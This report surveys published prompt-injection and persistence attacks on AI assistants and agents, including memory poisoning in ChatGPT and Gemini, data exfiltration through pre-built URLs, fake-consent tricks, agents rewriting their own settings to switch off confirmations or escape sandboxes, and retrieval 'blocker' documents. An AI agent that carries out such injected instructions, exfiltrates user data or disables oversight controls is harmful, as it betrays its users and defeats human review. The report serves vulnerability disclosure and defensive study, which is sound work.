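By the time of Tenable's research, ChatGPT was using a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to open web pages. SearchGPT could not see the user's memories, so a hostile page that took control of it should have gained little. However, ChatGPT read SearchGPT's output as part of the conversation. Tenable's researchers left a comment on a test blog that made SearchGPT end its summary with instructions addressed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT followed those instructions on a later turn because they appeared among its own earlier messages. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) calls this "Conversation Injection".

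The instructions would normally have been visible to the user, but a bug in how the ChatGPT website displayed code blocks let the researchers hide them while ChatGPT could still read them.

Tenable used a similar handover to store a false memory that the user wanted private information sent out with every response. ChatGPT applied this memory in every later chat. The url_safe check always allowed bing.com addresses, so the researchers sent the data out through Bing's search results, whose bing.com links forward visitors to other sites. Nobody can alter those links, so the researchers had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and made ChatGPT spell out the data by loading the corresponding links in order.

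Tenable tested several ways to deliver the first instruction:

- a comment under an article that the user asks ChatGPT to summarise
- a website that ChatGPT finds while answering an ordinary question, and that shows the hostile text only to SearchGPT
- a link that opens ChatGPT and submits a prompt as soon as the user clicks it.

The second route requires the least action from the victim, who never has to choose the hostile site. Tenable made it work with a site about a niche subject, the invented "LLM Ninjas" team, which had little competition in search results. Getting a hostile page into the results for a popular question could be much harder.

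*HackedGPT* reports that the vulnerabilities it describes were present in GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Tenable shows GPT-5 versions of its phishing, comment and search demonstrations, but demonstrates the memory attack only on the older ChatGPT 4o. Its screenshot of the memory write includes a "Memory updated" notice.

In July 2025 OpenAI said that it had improved its link check and added protections against prompts that submit themselves, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists the Bing problem as unresolved, and its advisory on the memory write lists no solution, but the timelines in both advisories stop in March 2025. SecurityWeek later reported that OpenAI had patched some of the vulnerabilities. These reports do not establish whether the memory write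 still works.

Radware's attack, ZombieAgent, faced two further restrictions. ChatGPT could not use its memory feature in a chat where it had already used a connected account such as Gmail, and it refused to open an attacker's link that came from memory. These rules should have stopped an attacker from using an email to plant a memory, or using a stored memory to send data out.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* found that the first barrier worked in only one direction. ChatGPT could not use memory after opening a connected account, but it could read memory first and then open the account. Instructions in a file the user shared could also make ChatGPT write to memory, so the attack used a file to plant two rules there. The first told ChatGPT that whenever the user sent a message, it should find a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. The second told ChatGPT to save any sensitive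 information the user shared.

The first rule also helps explain why the second barrier failed. The attacker could put the links in the email, so the memory entry did not need to contain one. Presumably the attacker could also change ChatGPT's instructions later by sending another email, much as Rehberger had done through his central server.

By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, which blocked the method SpAIware used. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these addresses one after another, unchanged. Tenable had found nearly the same method using Bing's links, and in both cases the attacker could rebuild the data from the order of the visits.

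The victim needed a connected mailbox and had to share the hostile file once. After that, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. Radware reports that those chats showed no visible sign of the attack. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes data theft "without user interaction", which fits Radware's separate email attack better than the memory attack, where someone has to share the file.

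Radware also changed a stored medical history, and says ChatGPT then gave harmful and misleading medical advice. This is one of the few demonstrations in which a false fact about the user could cause serious harm without any data leaving the account. Radware does not quote the advice, so it is hard to judge how dangerous it was.

Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public report to 8 January 2026. Radware's timeline lists a "100% success rate" for an upgraded version of the attack but does not give the number of attempts or the exact version. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack a day later, which is better evidence that it works. Radware does not say what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the fix blocked the memory write, the step from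 memory to email, or the ready-made links.

An attacker can also plant a memory without persuading the model. In October 2025 the security company LayerX reported that a malicious web page could write to ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery. The victim only had to click a link while logged in. When the victim later asked ChatGPT for help with a program, the planted memory made it add code that fetched more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT sometimes displayed a mild warning about the code.

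If LayerX is right, better protection against prompt injection would not have stopped the write to memory, because the request bypassed the conversation. LayerX withheld the technical details, a reasonable precaution that leaves outsiders unable to check the claim. LayerX says it reported the problem to OpenAI but does not mention a fix.

### Gemini and the user's next message

Google restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools when handling untrusted data, so an instruction in a document was not enough to make Gemini save something. Delayed tool invocation avoids this restriction by spreading the attack over two turns of the conversation.

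In the first turn, the user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include in its answer an instruction to save certain facts if the user replies with particular words. Gemini uses no tool at this point, so the restriction has nothing to block. In the second turn, the user replies with one of those words, and Gemini treats the save as something the user has just requested.

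Embrace The Red reports that the attack required little from the user. The rest of Rehberger's document was an ordinary text about Albert Einstein, and Gemini's summary ended by offering to tell the user more. The trigger words included both "yes" and "no", so either accepting or declining the offer could have triggered the attack. Gemini then stored a false nickname for the user, an age of 102, a liking for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the Earth is flat. When Rehberger asked Gemini for his age, it gave the false one.

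This attack left more traces than most. The conditional instruction appeared in the summary, so an attentive reader could have seen it before Gemini displayed its notice about the saved memory. The user could then delete the entries from the saved information page. Rehberger expected the instruction to become harder to spot as models produce longer answers.

He had reported the general technique to Google more than a year before the memory attack. Other researchers soon used the technique for different purposes. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put hostile instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the titles. An ordinary "thanks" from the victim could then make it open the windows of a smart home or start a Zoom video call. The paper lists 14 attack scenarios in five classes.

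One of the five classes is long-term memory poisoning, which Nassi and colleagues define as a change to Gemini's saved information that causes malicious activity in independent sessions. Their example is a memory that makes Gemini always recommend investing in one Kickstarter project. They did not demonstrate this attack. Instead, they cite an earlier blog post in the paper, and on the project's website Nassi, Cohen and Yair credit Rehberger by name.

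The paper's stated reason is to avoid repeating an existing demonstration. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later reported that the team had also tried and failed. Delayed tool invocation had triggered every other tool in the earlier research but could not make Gemini save a memory or schedule a recurring action. The SafeBreach researcher suspected a stricter check on features with lasting effects. The reports do not establish whether Google added such a check after Rehberger's tests or the calendar route worked less well than an uploaded document.

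Nassi and colleagues rate an attack's likelihood by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: the attacker's equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the user has to do. Their typical attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5 and is rated "very likely". They apply the same rating to every attack except phishing, including the planted memory. They call the impact of planted disinformation minor, which makes it a medium risk overall. None of the six factors is a measured success rate. The likelihood score reflects how easy an attempt would be, and the team had tried this attack without success.

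After receiving the report in February 2025, Google required users to confirm more sensitive actions, improved its handling of links and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded videos of them working on their own accounts. It also said it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, to check its defences.

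SafeBreach then tested the defences from outside, this time through phone notifications. Anyone who can message the victim on WhatsApp, Slack or SMS can put text into a notification, and Gemini reads that text when the user asks about new messages. The old version of delayed tool invocation now failed every time, but when Gemini itself asked whether the user wanted to open a window and the user said yes, the window opened.

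The researcher inferred from this that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last question, and accepted a bare "yes" only if it made sense as consent to the action. The next attack therefore made Gemini ask for consent in a form that the user would not understand or notice. SafeBreach calls this "Fake Context Alignment". In one version, Gemini asked for permission in Chinese and then asked a harmless question in English. In another, it displayed the request as the text of a link, which Gemini did not read aloud. The researcher also combined the two.

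The voice assistant made this easier because Gemini automatically opened the microphone after asking a question, and the user naturally answered. A driver might hear only the English question and never look at the screen.

This time the memory write worked. Gemini silently asked whether to remember the user's name as "Danny", the user said yes to the question they had heard, and Gemini saved the false name. The same method created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 PM. SafeBreach notes that memory belongs to the account, so an entry planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on the owner's tablet, computer or smart speaker. It presents this as a consequence of the design and does not describe a test on a second device.

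Rehberger had recommended asking users to confirm before Gemini saved a memory. In SafeBreach's attack, the user did confirm, but without knowing that they were answering a question. Confirmation protects memory only if the user can see or hear exactly what the assistant is about to save.

Google received the report on 17 August 2025 and confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had blocked the attacks. SafeBreach published the demonstration in June 2026, so by Google's account the attacks had stopped working before publication.

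### A poisoned summary in Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42's travel bot had no memory tool for an attacker to trigger, so the attack targeted the model that wrote its session summaries. That model's prompt template placed the finished conversation between two markers and surrounded it with instructions for writing the summary. The attacker controlled only the content of a web page that the bot had fetched. Unit 42 wrote a page that imitated the template's markers. The first forged marker made the conversation appear to end early, so the attacker's text seemed to belong to the developer's instructions. A made-up exchange then repeated the attacker's request to make the model more likely to include it in the summary.

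The model summarised the user's travel plans and then listed the attacker's instruction under an invented topic, "validation goal". The default template also included an instruction not to forget any detail of the conversation. This makes sense for a travel assistant, but it may have helped keep the attacker's text in the summary.

When the user came back to book a trip, the bot made a plan that included the attacker's "validation" step. It then used its ordinary web-reading tool to request a URL on the attacker's server, with the booking details included in the URL. If the developer had removed that tool, the bot could no longer have read websites.

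The developer was more likely than the user to notice something wrong, because Amazon offers logs of every prompt and response and a trace of the bot's reasoning, tool use and memory. These records help only if the developer turns them on and a person or program checks them.

The demonstration used Amazon's default templates and its Nova Premier model. Amazon's optional protections are a filter called Guardrails and a preliminary check by a model that the user's input is safe to process. Unit 42 reports no test with them switched on. Each user of the bot had a separate memory, so the poisoned summary could affect only the person who had supplied the link.

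### The cases compared

| Case | Entry route | What the user had to do | What the assistant stored | Later effect | Visible signs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red: false facts in ChatGPT | Google Doc or image; less reliably, a web page | Ask about the content | False personal facts | ChatGPT used them in new chats | "Memory updated" notice | User deletes the entries |
| Embrace The Red: SpAIware in ChatGPT | Website or document | Open it through ChatGPT | Instruction to send data out | Later chats went to the attacker | Entry in the memory list; the image could be invisible | App update closed the image route; the write stayed open |
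| Embrace The Red: Gemini | Uploaded document | Ask for a summary, then reply with a trigger word | False name, age and beliefs | Gemini gave the false age | Text in the summary; notice with a link | User deletes the entries |
| Unit 42: Bedrock travel bot | Web page | Give the bot a link | Instruction in the session summary | Booking details leaked days later | None in the chat; developer logs | Optional protections, according to Amazon |
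| Nassi and colleagues: Gemini | Invitation, email or shared file | Ask about events, mail or files | No demonstrated memory write | Spam, control of devices and data theft, among others | Altered answers in some scenarios | Confirmations, link checks and classifiers |
| Tenable: HackedGPT | Web comment, search result or prepared link | Ask for a summary, ask a question or click | Instruction to leak data in every response | Private data leaked across chats | "Memory updated" notice | Some flaws fixed; state of the write unclear |
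| LayerX: ChatGPT | Forged request from a web page | Click a link while logged in | Hidden instructions | Attacker's code added to a program | Sometimes a mild warning about the code | None reported |
| Radware: ZombieAgent in ChatGPT | Shared file, then an email | Share the file once, with mail connected | Two rules for later chats | Data leaked before each answer | None reported in later chats | OpenAI's fix of December 2025 |
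| SafeBreach: Gemini | Phone notification | Ask for messages and answer "yes" | False name; a daily task | Lasting false name; daily reading of messages | Foreign or unspoken text on the screen | Classifier update, confirmed in November 2025 |

The victims did ordinary things like asking for summaries, reading their messages, clicking links and saying yes. Avoiding suspicious files would have helped in some cases, but it offers little protection against attacks through a comment under a familiar article or a notification from a messaging app.

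The clearest warnings appeared when the assistant saved the memory, and later chats usually showed no notice. A user may notice a false age because it leads to a strange answer, but an instruction to leak data works best when the answers look normal. In that case, the main place to find the problem is the list of memories, which the Bedrock user did not have in the demonstration.

Fixing the product also does not necessarily remove false memories already saved in a user's account. When OpenAI closed the image route in 2024, it blocked one use of planted memories, but attackers could still plant them. None of the reports describes a company searching its users' accounts for entries that an attacker might have stored before a fix. Users would still have to find and delete these entries themselves, and an entry could become dangerous again if an attacker found another way to send data out, as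 Tenable and Radware both did.

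## Case reports: lasting changes to history, settings and shared systems

An assistant can still follow an attacker's instructions after its user deletes every saved memory. Gemini has personalised answers using its users' search histories, coding assistants read rule files and lists of connected tools, and some customer-service bots run code their developers wrote. In reports published between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers changed all of these without altering a saved memory.

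None of the reports describes a real victim, but several of the attacks go further than the memory demonstrations because they let the attacker run programs on the user's computer.

### Searches the user never made

Gemini had a search personalisation feature that tailored answers to the user's past Google searches. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that a hostile website could add searches to that history, and Gemini would then treat the attacker's text as the user's own searches.

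When the victim visited the site, its code made the browser start opening a Google search for the attacker's text, then cancelled the navigation a moment later. The victim stayed on the same page, but the search was already in their history. The researchers could not hide the search in an embedded frame, because the history seemed to record only searches that opened as separate pages.

Gemini did not process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers split their instructions across several searches. They also added many copies, which made the attack more reliable against people with long search histories. Tenable gives no success rate.

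In the demonstration, the planted searches made Gemini wait for a greeting from the user and then reply with a link that contained the user's saved information. The attacker received the information only if the user clicked the link. Tenable also found that Gemini's browsing tool could send the same information to an attacker's server without a click, as part of a request for a web page.

The attacker wanted to steal the victim's saved memories, and the attack did not change them. Deleting the memories would have left less to steal, but Gemini would still have read the planted searches.

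The attacker needed neither access to the victim's account nor the victim's email address, which is required to send a hostile invitation. Anyone who visited the site and later used the personalisation feature was at risk. Tenable does not report how long the effect lasted. The planted searches presumably stayed until the user deleted them. Adding many copies had helped the attack, so the planted searches may have lost influence as the user made new ones.

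In response, Google rolled back the model behind the feature and continued to strengthen its defences. A rollback stops Gemini from following the planted searches but leaves them in users' histories, and Tenable does not mention a clean-up.

Tenable found a similar weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps businesses' administrators understand server logs. Outsiders can write part of those logs, because a visitor's browser sends a short description of itself with each request and the server records it. Tenable sent instructions in place of that description, without logging in. When an administrator asked Gemini to explain the entry, the answer included a phishing link (a link to a fake login page that collects passwords). The entry affected only answers that drew on it, but it could have misled any colleague who asked about the same log. Google stopped displaying clickable links in log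 summaries.

### A backdoor in Google's code editor

Coding assistants keep their settings in ordinary files and can write files, so an attacker who can steer an assistant may be able to make it change its own settings.

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on 18 November 2025. The AI security company Mindgard reported a flaw the next day. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the attack started with a project folder containing a rules file and a prepared settings file. A rules file holds standing instructions from a project's developers, and Antigravity's system instructions required the model to follow such rules without exception. As soon as the user sent any message, even a greeting, the agent obeyed the rules file and overwrote Antigravity's own settings with the prepared ones.

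Those settings listed the outside tools that Antigravity could use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to other software. Each entry can include a command that starts the tool. Antigravity ran these commands every time it launched, before the user had opened a project or decided whether to trust one. Mindgard's command only created a harmless text file, but an attacker's command could have installed ransomware or stolen data with the user's privileges.

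The change survived completely uninstalling and reinstalling Antigravity, because the program kept the list in a file in the user's home folder, outside its own installation. To remove the backdoor, the user had to know about the file and delete it by hand.

The attacker had to get the two files into a project that the victim would open, and the victim had to mark the project as trusted. Marking it as trusted is weak evidence of consent, because Antigravity's agent never finished loading if the user declined. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the editor Antigravity is based on, a developer can decline to trust a project and still do most ordinary work.

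The product's other safeguards did not stop the attack either. Mindgard reports that the attack worked in the strictest review mode, with terminal commands switched off and with a setting that should have kept the agent from touching files outside the project. The researchers had to steer the agent towards one editing tool because another tended to ask the user for confirmation. The protection therefore depended on which tool the agent chose, but it should have applied to the file whichever tool the agent used.

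Google closed the report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and referred Mindgard to a public list of known issues. The list covered data theft through injected instructions, and the execution of commands when the user's settings allowed it. Mindgard replied that its attack fitted neither description. In the entry about commands, Google asked researchers to report cases in which automatic execution was off, as it had been in Mindgard's test.

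Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, after Mindgard published its findings, Google said it had passed the problem to the product team, though it initially judged the flaw too minor for a reward. Mindgard's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives no date for a fix, so it is unclear whether Google has fixed the flaw.

Mindgard argues that this was not prompt injection, because Antigravity was supposed to obey the rules file. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but it does not make the result more legitimate. A project's author may reasonably tell an assistant how to format code in that project, but Antigravity also let the author decide which programs would start on the user's computer long after the user had closed the project.

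### Assistants that rewrote their own settings

Johann Rehberger had found a related flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot a few months earlier. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot could write files in a project without asking, including the editor's settings file. Instructions hidden in a source file, a web page or a bug report could make Copilot add a line to that file that switched off all requests for confirmation. Copilot would then run the attacker's command.

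An attacker needed only to place text where Copilot would read it. Developers who used Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code on Windows, macOS or Linux were at risk. Rehberger did not test how long the change lasted, but the setting was in a file on disk and would presumably have stayed there until someone removed it. If the developer shared the project's settings, colleagues might have received the change too.

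Rehberger warned that developers often use several assistants in the same project, so an attacker who controls one could rewrite the settings of another. He also tried hiding the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in August. As of 13 August, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted no known exploitation in MITRE's record of the flaw.

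The flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, required even less cooperation from the user. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit it by posting a message in a public channel on the workplace chat service Slack. If a developer had connected Cursor to Slack, Cursor could fetch the message, and the text could lead its agent to propose a new entry in Cursor's list of MCP tools.

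Cursor saved the proposed edit before the user had accepted it and immediately started any newly listed tool, so the attacker's command ran before the user could click "reject". SecurityWeek, citing the company's advisory, reports that Cursor had never required approval for creating this file. Any connection that brings in outside text, such as a customer-support inbox, could have delivered the attack.

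Cursor received the report on 7 July 2025, merged a patch the next day and released it in version 1.3. Users of earlier versions were vulnerable if a connected tool brought in text that an attacker could write. The changed list was global, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, so an entry left in place could have affected other projects. Abu showed only that the command ran immediately, and did not check whether the entry survived a rejected edit or ran again in a later session. Mindgard's test of repeated launches is much better evidence of persistence.

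The same pattern appeared again in April 2026 with CVE-2026-30615, a flaw in the code editor Windsurf. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026), a hostile web document could make Windsurf register the attacker's tool and run its command, and the changed settings could persist. The Hacker News (2026) listed the flaw among about a dozen related ones and marked several of the others as patched, but not Windsurf's.

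Claude Code had a slightly different weakness, CVE-2026-25725, which let an attacker's code escape the sandbox it was already running in. Claude Code stopped sandboxed code from changing one settings file but did not protect a second file if that file did not exist yet. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) explains that sandboxed code could create the missing file and put commands in it. Those commands ran outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code, so the escape depended on the lasting change. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

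MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists these attacks separately from poisoned memories, under *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081). This entry covers changes that outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the same settings. It specifically includes switching off controls that require human oversight. OpenClaw's security documentation also lists "agent configuration tampering" as a threat.

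The separation makes technical sense because a poisoned memory has to influence the model again each time the product recalls it, and the model may ignore it, whereas ordinary software applies a settings file every time. Once the attacker's command was in Antigravity's tool list, the model's ability to recognise a hostile instruction made no difference.

### Rogue Agent

Companies use Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service, to build chatbots and voice assistants. These bots handle tasks in areas such as customer support, financial services and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). The security company Varonis found that someone allowed to edit one bot could take over other bots at the same company.

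Developers can add small Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a Dialogflow bot. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all bots in the same Google Cloud project, a container for a company's cloud services and permissions, ran their Code Blocks in a shared environment on Google's servers. Nothing restricted what the code could do, and it could overwrite the program that ran all of the project's Code Blocks.

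The attack took three steps:

1. The attacker edited one bot and added a Code Block that replaced the shared file with a modified copy.
2. The modified copy ran whenever a customer sent a message to any affected bot. It could read the conversation, send it to an outside server and insert replies that seemed to come from the bot, such as a request to log in again.
3. The attacker restored the original Code Block, so the bot's settings looked normal while the modified file stayed on the server.

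The attacker needed an account with permission to edit the playbooks (conversation instructions) of at least one bot. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) stresses that an outsider without such an account could not carry out the attack. The likely attackers would therefore have been employees, contractors or people with stolen logins. For example, a company might have given a contractor access to only its restaurant-booking bot, without realising that this also exposed its payments bot.

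Customers of every affected bot were at risk, even if they had never talked to the bot the attacker edited. Varonis tested only its own Google Cloud environment and does not claim that the attack could spread to other companies' projects.

Varonis calls the change persistent but does not say how long it lasts. Cloud services of this kind usually discard a container's local files when they replace the container, so an attacker might have had to repeat the attack after each replacement. Varonis does not say whether it tested this.

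Google received the report in November 2025, released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis knows of no attacks before the fix, but this is only modestly reassuring because Google's logs did not record changes to the file. The logs did record edits to playbooks, and Varonis advises companies to check these for unusual times, users or network addresses.

### Why deleting memories would not help

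The changes were all stored outside the assistant's saved memories:

| Case | What the attacker changed | What the attacker needed | Who was at risk | How long the change lasted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Search history | A visit to a hostile website | Users of search personalisation | Not measured | Google rolled back the model |
| Antigravity | Global list of tools | Files in a project the user trusted | Users who opened the project | Until the user deleted the file, even after reinstallation | Google closed the report, then reopened it; no confirmed fix |
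| Copilot | Project settings | Text that Copilot would read | Users of agent mode | Not tested; probably until someone removed the setting | Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 |
| Cursor | Global list of tools | A message that Cursor would fetch | Users of versions before 1.3 with a suitable connection | Later sessions not tested | Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 |
| Rogue Agent | Shared program on Google's servers | Permission to edit one bot | Customers of bots with Code Blocks in the same project | Duration not reported | Google completed the fix in June 2026 |

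Clearing Gemini's saved information would not have removed the planted searches from a user's history, and clearing an assistant's memories would not have removed the hostile command from a developer's settings file. Starting a new chat would not have helped either, because the software would have read the history or the settings again.

Users of a Dialogflow bot could not fix the problem by deleting anything, because the modified file was on a server that neither they nor the company running the bot could inspect. Only Google could repair the shared environment.

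### Manipulated assistant or compromised computer?

In the Gemini case, the assistant was manipulated in the full sense, because the attacker still needed the language model after planting the searches. The searches were only text, and they had no effect unless Gemini read and followed them. The attacker could do only what Gemini's tools and answers allowed.

In the Antigravity case, the attacker needed the model only once, to copy a file. After that, the editor ran the attacker's program at every launch, even if the user never sent another message. Security specialists would call this a compromised computer, and the AI agent was only the means of gaining access.

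Switching off Copilot's confirmations does not run anything by itself, so the attacker still had to make Copilot issue a command. Once that command had run, the attacker could install other software, as Rehberger demonstrated by making Copilot download malware that connected the computer to a remote control server. Restoring the original setting would have protected the user from the next unapproved command but would not have removed the malware.

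Rogue Agent was a conventional flaw in a cloud service, and exploiting it did not require the attacker to persuade a model. It would therefore probably not qualify for Google's AI reward programme, although its victims would have seen a chatbot asking for their password.

The harder disagreement is about who is responsible when a user has approved an action. In July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a group of flaws in six coding assistants involving symbolic links, which are files that redirect anything written to them to another file. A project could contain a link that looked like its own settings file but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When the assistant asked for permission to edit the file, it displayed only the harmless name.

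In one test, Claude Code noted in its reasoning that a symbolic link led to Claude's own settings file, but then asked the user to approve an edit to the project's settings, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the problem critical or high severity and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not released fixes by July, according to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026).

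Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was "outside our threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. This argument has some merit, since developers routinely run code from projects they download, and a hostile project can infect a computer without any AI. If an editor asks whether the user trusts a project and the user says yes, the company can reasonably expect the user to bear some of the responsibility.

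But the approval box named the wrong file, so the user's click was no more meaningful as consent than the "yes" in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini. Trusting a folder also does not obviously include permission to change files outside it, especially the file that controls what the assistant may do in every other project. Current versions of Claude Code warn about symbolic links. Anthropic says it added the warning in early February as routine hardening, before it received Wiz's report.

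## Persistent denial of service: demonstrations and experiments

An attacker needs less skill to stop an assistant from answering than to make it leak data or give biased advice, because commercial assistants are already designed to refuse some requests and the planted text only has to trigger a refusal.

Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes how the attack unfolds:

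1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a website or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The instructions make ChatGPT save a false preference to memory. According to this entry, the user likes every question answered with an apology that ChatGPT is under maintenance.
3. ChatGPT displays its "Memory updated" notice.
4. Every new chat loads the preference, and ChatGPT answers each message with the apology.
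5. The user opens the list of memories and deletes the entry, or turns memory off, and ChatGPT works again.

The attack uses the memory feature as OpenAI designed it, without breaking anything in the service. People use memory to tell ChatGPT how they like their answers, for example short or in French. The planted entry has the same form, but following it prevents ChatGPT from answering. A check that tests only whether an entry looks like a user preference would accept it.

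The false notice also makes the attack harder to diagnose. A user who reads that ChatGPT is under maintenance has reason to wait rather than check the memory settings. Asking ChatGPT what is wrong would presumably produce the same apology, so the user has to fix the problem outside the chat.

Embrace The Red shows the attack in a video but gives no success rate. The first half of the attack, planting a memory, remains realistic. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.5 to store fabricated memories in up to 99.8% of attempts. Those memories contained false information about users, so it is still unclear whether a current model would obey a stored preference that made it useless.

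The maintenance notice stopped ChatGPT from answering anything. Other attacks disable a single feature or block the answer to a single question. Some only make the assistant slower or more expensive to run.

### Documents that block an answer

Many assistants answer questions from a searchable store of documents, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If outsiders can add to the store, one of those passages may come from an attacker.

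Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single passage, which they call a blocker document, could make a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system decline a question it had previously answered. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, and an employee might use one to hide customer complaints. A refusal suits these purposes better than a false answer because it gives users no claim to fact-check.

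The attacker can add one document and edit it repeatedly, but cannot see or change the other documents and does not know which model the system uses. The attacker also knows the exact wording of the question. That assumption is realistic for a standard questionnaire or a query built into a product, but less so for users who write their own questions.

A blocker has two parts. The first repeats the victim's question, so that the search will judge the document relevant. This worked more than 97% of the time, and the search never returned a blocker for a different question. The second part makes the model decline, and the researchers tried three ways of writing it:

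- a plain instruction to ignore the other passages and give a refusal
- a text that another model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote to make the question seem unanswerable
- a string of 50 tokens that a search program improved by trial and error.

The search program started with 50 exclamation marks. In each round it picked one position, tried 32 random replacements and put each version into the store. It then submitted the question and kept the version that brought the answer closest to a chosen refusal. The finished string, like a planted false statement, contained no instruction for a filter to catch.

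The researchers tested 100 questions from each of two large collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of web pages. They counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. On six small and medium-sized open models, the optimised documents blocked between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal. Plain instructions blocked more questions in some tests, reaching 90% on Llama 2, but blocked only 6% in one test on Mistral. The texts from GPT-4 Turbo usually blocked the fewest.

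All of these models date from before 2025, so the rates are not estimates for current products. Even against these older models, the best method took an average of 160 rounds of search, or roughly 5,000 versions of the document, each followed by a query. The operator of a real system might notice someone editing one review thousands of times. An attacker could practise on a private copy instead, but blockers made for one of the six models worked on another at most 19% of the time. Documents optimised directly against larger commercial models blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o, but ten questions are too few to rank the models.

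An attacker can avoid the trial and error by exploiting the model's safety training. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted documents that paired an ordinary question with a clearly dangerous request. A model that reads both may refuse both, even though the user asked only the ordinary question.

The attacker in this study never queries the system. The simpler version of the attack used one document for each question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, it blocked 79% of the targeted questions on GPT-4 and 97% on the smallest Llama 2 model. The attack was much less effective against GPT-4 on the other two collections, where the rate was about 25%. All eight models were old by the time of publication, so these figures are also historical.

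A more elaborate version grouped similar questions and wrote one document to block each group, but it required knowledge of the search model's internals. Suo and colleagues stress that their added documents made up at most 0.112% of the total collection, though the collections held millions of texts. For HotpotQA, planting one document for each question required more than 4,000 documents. An attacker could block one answer with little effort but would need a large, sustained effort to disable a whole knowledge base this way.

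A blocker in a company's document store affects everyone who asks the question it targets, until someone finds and removes it, whereas a false preference planted in ChatGPT's memory affects only one account. The people affected by a blocker may not suspect a fault, because these systems can also fail to answer without an attack. Suo and colleagues had to discard 43% of the HotpotQA questions because the system could not answer them even before any attack.

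### Making a safety filter reject harmless requests

Some services run a separate filter that classifies each request as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Researchers have mostly looked for harmful requests that such filters miss. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) studies the opposite error, the rejection of harmless requests.

The attack targets the prompt template, which is text that an app stores in a configuration file on the user's computer and adds to everything the user types. If u is the user's harmless text and t is the template, the filter f should return 0, meaning safe, for the combined request u + t. The attacker replaces t with an altered template t′ so that f(u + t′) = 1 for as many harmless texts u as possible. The filter then rejects the user's normal questions because of a few words the user never sees.

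An obviously dangerous sentence in the template would trigger the filter, but anyone who opened the file would notice it. The researchers therefore started with such a sentence and used a program to swap and delete words, keeping changes that made the text shorter and less recognisable but still triggered the filter. The result was typically a short, garbled phrase.

An attacker with full access to the internals of Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes for anyone to use, could make it block over 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters. Without that access, the attack still blocked about 86% when the text was at the beginning or end of the request, but only 51% when it was at random positions. The 86% figure is more relevant because a template normally puts its text in the same place every time.

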